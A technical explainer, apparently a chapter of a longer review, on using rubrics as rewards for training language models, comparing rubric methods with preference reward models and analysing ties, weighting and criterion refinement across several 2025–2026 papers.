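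They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, working from a reference answer to each prompt. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini graded them. In the baseline, GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a rubric.

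The medical test was HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The version of *Rubrics as Rewards* in the ICLR 2026 proceedings reports that the best rubric method beat direct scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Both are relative improvements, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31%.

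The best method overall was implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score. Adding up separate verdicts on each criterion did less well, and the team calls fixed weights potentially brittle. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to get high scores from this grader would do well on HealthBench too. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed correct answers, and the improvement there was much smaller.

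A follow-up experiment shows how much of the benefit came from the rubrics and how much from the reference answers. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score from the grader | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Score guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The grader saw the reference answer in the first row, and the model that wrote the rubric saw it in the second. A rubric raised the score by 8.1 points without reference answers and by 4.2 points with them. The weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, practically a tie with the 31.7% from scoring against a reference answer, although Gunjal and colleagues write that it "significantly" beat that method. Rubrics and reference answers probably help for similar reasons, since the grader can use either to see what a good answer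 should contain.

Listing the criteria before grading seems to help even when the list contains nothing the grader didn't already know. When GPT-4o mini both wrote the rubrics and did the grading, with no reference answers, the policy scored 32.7%. A policy trained on GPT-4o mini's direct scores reached 23.9%, though with slightly fewer training prompts. This suggests that the benefit of rubrics doesn't depend on a stronger model passing on its medical knowledge. It is good evidence for splitting the judgment into separate criteria, but HealthBench also awards points for separate criteria and so favors a policy trained to cover them.

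The weights hardly seem to matter. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Including more criteria did help, since training on only the essential ones gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics.

### Who writes the criteria?

Most training uses rubrics written by models because expert rubrics are expensive. In the same HealthBench experiment, Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy on the clinicians' criteria. It scored 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics with reference answers and 32.0% for those without. They report no margins of error, and the 1.1-point gap between the top two scores could easily be chance.

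It is still surprising that the clinicians' rubrics didn't perform best, because clinicians also wrote the rubrics used in the test. Perhaps the expertise matters more than who turns it into criteria. A reference answer supplies medical content, and a model can turn that content into a checklist well enough. But this is only one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter policy. A stronger policy may already cover everything a model would list, and then an expert's less obvious criteria would help more.

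*RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, compared rubrics more directly, on the same answers to 200 training tasks. Rubrics from three models produced much the same pattern of scores as a rubric revised by people, but the revised one was generally stricter. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those of the human-revised one by 0.115 on average. When GPT-5.1 wrote its rubrics five times, the scores from those versions differed from one another by 0.120 on average.

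People who revise a draft may keep more of it than they would have written themselves, which would make the two kinds of rubric look more alike than they are. To avoid this, experts wrote all 2,593 criteria for *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, from scratch, and others reviewed them. The benchmark also separates the criteria that an adequate report must meet from optional ones.

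Expert criteria can be used to train a model without much data. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run on 402 prompts, with about seven criteria each and a fifth of the prompts held back for testing. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and answers became a third shorter, so the model wasn't just adding material to satisfy more criteria. The team also used the held-back prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which slightly inflates the result.

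*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that model-written criteria can be well formed but only loosely connected to the facts of the task, because the model relies on what it remembers. The paper addresses this by having the model research the question before writing the criteria. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* derives rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and lets the grader consult supporting material that the policy never sees.

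Showing the rubric writer some imperfect answers also helps. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled answers of varying quality to each prompt and asked a model to write a checklist of all the ways those answers could fail. A model trained on these checklists scored 78.6 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. A model trained on checklists written from the prompt alone scored 76.9, slightly below the untrained model's 77.3.

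Differences between rubric writers can be modest, though. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three policies on rubrics from several automatic methods, and every method improved every policy. The best rubrics raised one small model's win rate on AlpacaEval by 56% in relative terms, and the second-best rubrics gave most of the same gain.

### Learning to write rubrics from preferences

Human choices can also train the model that writes the rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Rubric-ARM. One model reads a prompt and writes a rubric. A second model, the judge, reads the rubric and two answers, comments on each criterion and picks the better answer. The judge doesn't add up weights, but the rubric distinguishes hard rules from softer principles.

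The rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge picks the answer that the dataset marks as preferred, and 0 otherwise. The judge earns the same reward for its pick, plus another for following the required format. The two models take turns training, and each stays fixed while the other trains. If both changed at once, a wrong pick could come from a bad rubric or from bad judging, and the training signal would be very noisy. The judge trains first. Reversing the order lowered the average score on tests of picking the better answer from 74.8 to 72.4. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that trained its two parts separately by imitation, scored 70.1.

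A good rubric can help a judge choose the right answer. In one example, a user writes a solemn paragraph about the suffering caused by wars, then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Other judges preferred an answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM generated a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and chose the answer that did.

However, a rubric can earn this reward without containing the annotators' actual reasons, as long as its criteria pick the answer they preferred. For example, "covers the topic in depth" would earn a reward even if annotators had simply chosen the longer answers. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on emotional support, notes that a rubric can also rank two answers correctly while giving the wrong dimension the most weight. The paper adds a reward for weights that match the kinds of support the preferred answer gives.

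*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) adds a model's rating of the rubric to the reward, but the comparisons are still the only part that comes from people. Rubrics made this way still depend on preference data and inherit its biases, though they may make its patterns easier to read and correct.

### Rubrics against preference reward models

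Viswanathan and colleagues tested more directly whether rubrics can replace preferences, because their baselines included two reward models trained on preference data, Skywork and ArmoRM. They used checklists to label pairs for DPO rather than as rewards for GRPO.

They took 130,000 real user requests and sampled two answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had written a checklist for each request, with an importance weight for every item. It also scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. For items such as "contains the letter R at least three times", a small program also checked the answer, and the team averaged its result with the model's score. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one. The team kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item, which removed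 most near-ties, much as in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Each row of the table shows the same starting model after DPO training on labels from a different source. The first three tests check whether answers obey explicit constraints, and the last two measure general helpfulness.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
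| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Direct scores, 72B judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Ratings on four attributes, 72B judge | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| ArmoRM, preference reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork, preference reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklists, 72B judge | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
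| Rubric-ARM (2026) | 80.4 | 83.7 | – | 57.8 | 42.5 |

With the same judge, checklists beat direct scores on all five tests. The programs explain only part of this advantage. On a stricter FollowBench measure, the share of answers that meet every constraint, checklists without programs still scored 73.8, against 70.3 for direct scores. Checklists also beat ratings of four fixed attributes on every test except AlpacaEval, which suggests that choosing criteria separately for each prompt helps.

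The results against the preference reward models are mixed. Checklists did better on the three tests of constraints, which work rather like checklists. Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and clearly ahead on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too strong, though checklists were the only method in the paper that improved on the starting model in every test.

The comparison is also uneven in both directions. The checklist method used a 72-billion-parameter judge, while Skywork has 27 billion parameters and ArmoRM 8 billion, but both reward models had learned from other data. A fairer test would have people choose between the same pairs of answers that were scored with the checklists, and neither this team nor Xu and colleagues did that.

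The last row of the table comes from Xu and colleagues, who used Rubric-ARM to label pairs for the same starting model. Rubric-ARM beat Skywork on every test they shared, including the two on which checklists had lost. However, the lead on AlpacaEval is only one point, and the team copied the Skywork scores from earlier papers instead of repeating the runs. When they also used Rubric-ARM as a reward for GRPO, the policy averaged 55.4 across several tests, compared with 52.3 when the reward came from RM-R1, a reward model that generates reasoning before its verdict.

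These are the best results for rubrics against preference reward models in this group of experiments. But Rubric-ARM also learned from preferences, so its success shows that a rubric can be a better way to use preference data, not that a developer can do without the data.

### Rubrics in a released model

Huang and colleagues, from the Chinese company Ant Group and Zhejiang University, report using rubric rewards to train Rubicon-preview, an open-weight model. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B and built more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people, some by models and some by both. Some rubrics applied to a whole type of task and others to a single prompt. They trained on only about 5,000 examples, after filtering out prompts on which the starting model scored very low and prompts on which it already scored so high that it had little to learn from them.

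Rubicon-preview averaged 70.5 on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, up from 65.3. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.1. The biggest gain, 13 points, came on Judgemark, which measures how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points.

This experiment can't show whether rubrics are better than preferences, because the team compared the trained model with the untrained starting model and a different company's model. Almost any sensible reward might have improved the starting model's writing. The team didn't train another copy of the starting model with a model judge's direct scores, a preference reward model or human choices.

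After rubric training, Rubicon-preview lost 1.9 points on IFEval, 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on a coding test, although it gained 4.2 on one set of competition math problems. Huang and colleagues found that training on one kind of rubric could weaken the skills targeted by another. A version trained only on creativity and empathy dropped about six points on two tests of following instructions, and a version trained only on instructions lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. They called this a seesaw effect and trained in stages, with strict instructions first and open-ended tasks later.

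*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also independently finds that Rubicon-preview improved on Arena-Hard but got worse at following precise instructions, on both IFEval and a similar test, IFBench. The same starting model improved on every test in the paper when it was trained with rubrics for each prompt, an overall score and programs that check the hard constraints. A rubric grader may be the wrong tool for counting words or checking a format, which a few lines of code can do exactly.

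## Can a rubric separate an excellent answer from a good one?

The five-item rubric for the ibuprofen question gave both answers 0.9, so training favored neither. Suppose the rubric's writer adds a criterion worth two points, "tells her to check before taking any more ibuprofen". B meets it and A doesn't, so B now gets 11 of 12 points (0.92) and A gets 9 (0.75). If the two weaker answers in the GRPO group also miss it, B's advantage rises from +0.9 to about +1.3 and A's falls from +0.9 to about +0.4, while the weaker answers get about −0.4 and −1.3.

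The effect is larger if all four answers score 0.9, because GRPO then provides no training signal until their scores differ. If only one answer meets the new criterion, it gets an advantage of +1.7 and the others get −0.6. GRPO rescales the scores, so a criterion worth half a point produces the same advantages here as one worth ten. When answers tie on everything else, the policy trains entirely on the remaining difference, which could be an important detail, a trivial one or a grading mistake.

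### How often do answers tie?

Yazdani and colleagues tested four sets of rubrics on answers from three small models. Depending on the model and the set, between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group. When the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts, such a criterion adds the same amount to every answer's reward, so it has no effect on GRPO training. It may be so easy that every answer meets it, or so hard that none does.

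Ties in the total score are less common. In groups of eight, 5.8% of pairs had equal rewards on medical questions and 20.6% on science questions.

The team also had the grader judge each answer three times, and 1.27% of verdicts differed from the consensus. That rate is very low, but scoring eight answers on ten criteria takes 80 verdicts, so a typical group would contain about one inconsistent verdict. That verdict hardly matters if the answers differ in many other ways, but if they would otherwise tie, it could be the only thing the policy learns from.

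### Why errors among the best answers matter most

As in the derivation of DPO, training with a drift penalty scales the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so most of the probability ends up on the answers with the highest rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Chasing the Tail* to work out which errors in the reward do the most harm.

Their theorem makes two assumptions. One is that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This amounts to measuring quality by rank, so an answer at 0.7 is better than 70% of what the starting model writes. The other is that the reward only reorders the answers, so the rewards are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trained policy's average quality is then a weighted average:

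$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

Here $u$ is a reward, $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that receive it, and $w(u)$ is the weight of those answers. Because quality is a rank, this average is also the policy's win rate against the starting model. Drift depends only on $\beta$, so the formula compares good and bad rewards fairly, at equal drift.

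The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ makes the top of the scale so important. With a penalty of 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards carries about 63% of the weight, and the lowest tenth carries less than 0.01%. The formula gives these win rates for rewards with different mistakes:

| Mistake in the reward | Win rate, penalty 0.1 | Win rate, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worst tenth in reverse order | 0.90 | 0.99 |
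| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Everything except the best tenth in reverse order | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Sampling nine answers from the starting model and keeping the best would also give a win rate of 0.90, and keeping the best of 99 would give 0.99. At the gentler setting, reversing the best tenth lowers the win rate by only one percentage point, though that is still about 8,000 times the drop from reversing the worst tenth. At the stronger setting, the drop is eight points.

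Harder training can make the policy worse. With the best tenth reversed, the win rate peaks at about 0.925 near a penalty of 0.04, then falls as the penalty shrinks further. This is a small example of reward over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the measured reward while real quality stalls or falls.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training. The last row supports this only for a policy that training has changed a lot. At a penalty of 0.1, a reward that ranks the best tenth of answers correctly and the rest in reverse does far worse than one that ranks the best tenth in reverse and the rest correctly.

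The theorem also doesn't fully cover rubrics, because it considers rewards that only reorder answers, and a rubric can give answers of different quality the same score. If a rubric gave the best tenth of answers the same top score, a policy strongly optimized against it would choose among them in the same proportions as the starting model, and its win rate would be about 0.95. So a tie lowers the win rate roughly half as much as reversing the order. The theorem also assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards, so it doesn't cover a reward that favors the longer of two equally good answers.

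### Turning a difference into a criterion

Writing criteria that distinguish excellent answers from good ones requires examples of excellent answers, which the policy rarely produces. Stronger models do produce them, but in a recognizable style, and a preference reward model trained on them may learn to reward that style. Zhang and colleagues argue that a rubric avoids this problem because it rewards only what its criteria mention.

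The method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone, with criteria weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 then receives the rubric, two strong answers and a message that the rubric isn't good enough to separate high-quality answers. It looks for differences between the two answers and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria. The instructions suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria, which is sensible because verdicts vary most on a criterion that half the answers meet.

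The full version repeats this several times. In each round, the current rubric scores a pool of answers, and GPT-4.1 refines the rubric again using the two highest-scoring answers as the next pair.

In one example, a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Both answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20, with identical verdicts on all nine criteria. GPT-4.1 then adds two points to the rubric for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis and one for noting that the clot may affect other nerves, and makes some smaller changes. The answers now score 25 and 22 out of 27.

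The imaging criterion is good because a doctor would want that scan. But the example also shows how much the result depends on which differences GPT-4.1 picks. The losing answer explains how an infection could have spread from the girl's tear duct through veins without valves, but it gets no extra credit for this under the new rubric. The winning answer, as printed, never mentions the pain at the corner of her eye, yet it gets three points for linking that pain to its cause. The printed answer may have been shortened. If not, the grader made a mistake, and correcting it would have put the losing answer ahead from the start.

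### What the refined rubrics achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on health, finance and general prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader. They refined rubrics using a pair of answers, either "good" ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the last version in the table, they chose the pairs from the answers of 16 leading models.

The first two results columns show how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, on 1,000 prompts. The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, and the weak pairs came from the untrained base model. The win rates are for the trained policy against Qwen3-8B, again judged by GPT-4.1.

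| Training | Strong pairs | Weak pairs | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Win rate, finance | Win rate, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 35.9% |
| Unrefined rubric | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 31.3% |
| Rubric refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 33.5% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 36.8% |
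| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 38.7% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 39.7% |

Because ties counted as errors, an accuracy of 40.3% doesn't necessarily mean the rubric did worse than guessing. Counting ties this way also makes the improvement hard to interpret. If the new criteria had broken ties at random in 18% of the pairs, half of those pairs would have come out right, and accuracy would have risen by nine points, about as much as it did. The figures don't separate ties from wrong orderings, so they can't rule this out.

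The trained policies are better evidence. Criteria that broke ties at random would give the policy nothing useful to learn, but the win rate in health rose from 21.7% to 34.4%, and it also rose in finance and on general prompts. The version with varied models trained the best policy in all three areas, even though it scored 1.3 points lower on strong pairs than the version with four pairs from one model. With 1,000 prompts, the 1.3-point gap could easily be chance.

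GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the correct answers for the accuracy test and judged the policies. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't affect the comparison between rubrics. The win rates therefore show that refined rubrics better capture GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's. HealthBench provides a partial check because clinicians wrote its criteria. The score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351, a smaller but still useful gain.

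The unrefined rubric was a weak baseline. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a higher win rate than the rubric in health and on one set of general prompts, although the rubric did much better in finance. A preference reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of the base model's own answers also beat the unrefined rubric in health, by 26.8% to 21.7%. Adding pairs of Gemini's answers raised the reward model's win rate to 30.7% but left its HealthBench score unchanged at 0.303. The team suspects that the extra pairs taught the reward model surface features that the judge favors.

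The best refined rubric beat this reward model on both measures, but it was also built from more data. The rubric drew on four comparisons per prompt and answers from 16 leading models, while the reward model was trained on two comparisons per prompt, with answers only from Gemini and the base model. A fairer test would train the reward model on GPT-4.1's choices between exactly the pairs used to refine the rubrics.

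In longer training runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubric or on a rubric refined with one pair peaked early and then got worse. When the rubric was refined with four pairs from varied models, the decline came much later. This fits the theory, since the more a policy is optimized, the more it depends on how the rubric ranks the best answers.

The team built one of its two general prompt sets by hand, leaving out creative writing and any prompt without an objectively better answer. So the results provide little evidence about pairs where the choice is a matter of taste.

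### Adding criteria while the policy learns

A rubric that separates a policy's current answers may stop doing so once the policy improves. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria throughout training. At each step, the current policy and a control policy each answer the prompt eight times. The control is either the starting model or the policy from one step earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs, one answer from each policy, and lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover. It turns these into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, leaving about eight new ones. The grader then scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.

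The paper gives a formal reason for this. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. But adding criteria helps only if they belong in the sum, since a spurious criterion would add an error of its own.

In one example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the paper presents as a good feature that the rubric leaves out. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this difference would train the policy to make a false claim.

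They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts and, separately, on expert science and math questions, starting from human-written rubrics. In one baseline, o3-mini looked at one answer at a time instead of comparing two. The first three columns of numbers come from the general training and the last two from the expert training.

| Criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Expert questions, win rate | GPQA-Diamond |
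|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 36.2 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, control is the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, control is the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

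The headline gain on AlpacaEval, from 46.4 to 55.0, shrinks to 2.4 points after the correction for length. The same correction erases the entire 16-point gain from the human-written rubrics. Still, the added criteria improved every score in the table over human-written rubrics alone, though the improvement on GPQA-Diamond is only about four questions out of 198.

Criteria that o3-mini drew from pairs of answers usually did better than those it drew from single answers, which suggests that comparing answers helps a model identify what matters. But the single answers came only from the starting model, while every pair included one from the current policy. Seeing the current policy's answers may have helped as much as the comparison. Giving o3-mini single answers from the current policy would separate the two explanations.

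### Weighting criteria by how well they discriminate

Both methods so far add new criteria. A developer can also keep the existing criteria and look for a better way to combine their verdicts. That could break the tie between A and B, which earned their points on different criteria. It couldn't separate the two answers about the blood clot, because they received the same verdict on every criterion.

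Yazdani and colleagues call their version of this approach Rubric Response Theory. In the standard item response model, a criterion's difficulty doesn't affect which answer ranks higher. To make difficulty count, the team replaces the logistic curve with $\Phi$, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution:

$$P(c_j = 1) = \Phi\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

As before, $\theta$ is the answer's quality, $a_j$ the criterion's sharpness and $b_j$ its difficulty. The reward is the value of $\theta$ that best explains all the verdicts together, with a pull towards zero:

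$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \left[\sum_j \log P(c_j \mid \theta) - \frac{\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term comes from assuming that quality is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. This assumption keeps the estimate finite even for an answer that meets every criterion.

Suppose that $\sigma$ and every $a_j$ are 1, and that the three criteria both answers meet are easy, with a difficulty of −1. Let the blood test have a difficulty of 0 and the warning symptom a difficulty of 2. An answer of average quality would mention the blood test half the time and the symptom only about 2% of the time. The estimated quality is 0.62 for A and 0.72 for B. In this model, meeting a criterion that few answers meet is strong evidence of quality, so B's mention of the symptom outweighs its failure to mention the blood test.

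That is reasonable if answers rarely meet the criterion because it is demanding. But they may also rarely meet it because it is irrelevant, and the curve is the same in both cases. The formula also leaves out the weights that the rubric's writer assigned, so the three points for the kidney warning and the one point for the blood test no longer affect the reward.

The method breaks only some ties. In groups of eight, it cut the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical questions, but only from 20.6% to 19.1% on science questions. Most of the remaining pairs presumably have identical verdicts, so only a new criterion could separate them.

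The training results are mixed too. With Qwen3.5-4B, the policy trained on the new reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the one trained on the ordinary weighted sum, averaged over four test sets. It also did 0.8 points better than a policy trained with POW3R, a method that keeps the writer's weights but raises them for criteria on which the current answers differ. With Qwen3.5-2B, the new reward did 0.2 points worse than the weighted sum, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it did 0.1 points better. Each condition had only one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain may be partly due to chance.

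Saving money may be the method's more dependable benefit. The same model can predict which unchecked criterion would be most informative about the current answers, usually one they have about an even chance of meeting rather than one they will all pass or all fail. With Qwen3.5-4B, checking half of the criteria this way kept the average score within 0.1 points of the weighted sum using all of them, and cut requests to the grader by 49% on medical and science questions.

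### Rewarding rubric writers for finding differences

Another option is to train the model that writes the rubrics to produce criteria that discriminate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, do this without any human preferences. Their generator writes eight rubrics for a prompt. A fixed language model then writes one answer to satisfy each rubric, and every rubric scores all eight answers. Criterion $k$ of rubric $i$ earns the reward

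$$r_{ik} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j} + 0.1\,d_i + 0.1\,d_{ik} - 0.1\,u_{ik}$$

Here $m$ is the number of valid rubrics, $s_{ij}$ is the score that rubric $j$ gives to the answer written for rubric $i$, and $P_j$ is the highest possible score under rubric $j$. The first term is high if the answer written for a rubric also scores well under the other rubrics, which suggests that the rubric covers most of what matters.

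The next two terms reward separating the answers. $d_i$ is the spread of rubric $i$'s scores across the answers, and $d_{ik}$ is the spread of the verdicts on criterion $k$ alone. A criterion's spread is highest, at 0.5, when four of the eight answers meet it, and zero when all eight do. The last term, $u_{ik}$, penalizes a criterion if others in the same rubric give exactly the same verdicts.

Chen and colleagues tested the generator on 700 prompts with expert-written rubrics. They scored eight models' answers to each prompt with both the generated and the expert rubric, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the average rank correlation rose from 0.324 before this training to 0.438 after training with the first term alone. Adding the two discrimination terms raised it to 0.443, and then adding the repetition penalty raised it to 0.452.

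The reward for discrimination contributed very little. It lowered the share of prompts on which the generated rubric picked the experts' best answer from 37.3% to 34.4%, and adding the repetition penalty brought it back to 37.6%. Raising the coefficient on the spread of single criteria from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agreement worse, with the correlation falling from 0.452 to 0.409, probably because a criterion can divide answers without having anything to do with quality. For example, "Uses bullet points" would get the full bonus if half of the answers used them.

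The paper also includes a test on strong answers, limited to the three that scored highest under the expert rubric. The table compares agreement on all eight answers with agreement on those three.

| Rubrics from | Best answer picked, all eight | Best answer picked, top three | Pairs ordered correctly, all eight | Pairs ordered correctly, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.1% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 35.2% |
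| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 42.5% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| GenRubric-8B | 37.6% | 55.2% | 60.9% | 48.3% |

Guessing would find the best of three answers about a third of the time, so 55.2% is well above chance. But GenRubric ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and guessing would get about half right if the experts' rubrics seldom tied. As in *Chasing the Tail*, a tie counts as an error when the expert rubric prefers one answer. The top three answers may also be so close that small grading errors in the expert scores change their order.

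Ties affected the comparison with other rubric writers even more. The Rubric-ARM generator, which learned from human preferences, found the best of eight answers only 3.7% of the time, although guessing would find it about 12.5% of the time. A generated rubric fails this test if any answer the experts rated lower shares its top score. Rubric-ARM's rubrics were about a ninth as long as GenRubric's, so they probably tied far more answers, and they were written for a judge that doesn't add up points.

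### The comparison behind the criterion

The two methods that write finer criteria for training a policy, *Chasing the Tail* and OnlineRubrics, both do so by comparing answers in pairs, so their rubrics record comparisons rather than replace them. Unlike an ordinary preference label, a rubric includes the reason for the preference, which the grader can apply to answers nobody has compared. In the main health experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt on each of two passes through the data, so a single comparison could affect the rewards of 32 new answers.

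A bad comparison has as wide an effect as a good one, and here a language model makes the comparison. Neither GPT-4.1 nor o3-mini was told which answer people preferred, so each had to judge which differences made an answer better. The wording of the request probably matters too. GPT-4.1 is told that the rubric isn't good enough and instructed to improve it, even if the two answers are equally good. The instructions for o3-mini are more careful because they let it return an empty list if no new criterion is needed.

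GenRubric avoids pairwise labels, but its criteria also come entirely from models, and agreement among eight rubrics from one generator could just mean that they all have the same flaw. In all of these systems, a person can at least read the criteria. A chemist who saw "says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide" on a list could cross it out before training, whereas a preference reward model has no written criteria to check.

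## Do judges order answers better by scoring parts or by comparing wholes?

A readable list of criteria isn't much use if it leads judges to rank the worse answer first. Scoring several qualities separately may make this less likely, because judges make a separate mistake on each quality and these mistakes partly cancel in the total.

Suppose, for illustration, that answer A is truly better than answer B by 0.2, and that a judge who compares them as wholes perceives this difference plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The judge picks A whenever the sum is above zero, which happens 58% of the time.

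Now suppose quality is the average of five attributes, and the judge estimates the difference on each one with an error of the same size. For $k$ attributes whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance of picking the better answer is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{(1+(k-1)\rho)/k}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the true average difference, 0.2, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, as before. With independent errors, the judge is right 67% of the time. If the errors correlate at 0.8, perhaps because of a halo effect, accuracy falls to 59%, and adding more attributes would hardly raise it. The average of five people's overall impressions would also be right 67% of the time if their errors were independent, so asking more people is a simpler alternative to splitting the judgment.

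Leaving out an attribute can outweigh the benefit of averaging scores. Suppose B is better by 0.05 on each of four attributes, and A is better by 1.2 on a fifth. Averaged over all five, A is better by 0.2, but a judge who scores only the first four will pick A 46% of the time, even with independent errors. Adding judges makes this worse. With 100 independent judges, the average of their four-attribute scores favors A only 16% of the time, while the average of 100 overall impressions favors A 98% of the time.

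Yes-or-no criteria can erase the gain from scoring parts, because they turn small differences into ties. Suppose the judge checks only whether each answer meets a fairly low standard on each of the five attributes. Under the same assumptions, A might pass each check 94% of the time and B 90%. The two answers would then tie on total score about half the time. If a coin toss settles those ties, A wins 58% of the time, no more often than in the holistic comparison.

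### The argument before language models

This calculation uses essentially the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Bradley–Terry replaces its normal curve with a logistic one. Thurstone observed that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can rate one thing alone.

Alastair Pollitt, a British researcher on educational assessment, promoted pairwise comparison as an alternative to marking schemes. Teachers compare students' essays in pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which comparing complex work, such as essays, was more reliable than scoring it with rubrics and took less mental effort.

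Royce Sadler raised a more basic objection to rubrics in a 2009 article on preset criteria. Experienced assessors recognize qualities they find hard to list in advance, so a fixed list may leave out part of what makes a piece of work good, like the missing fifth attribute in the illustration.

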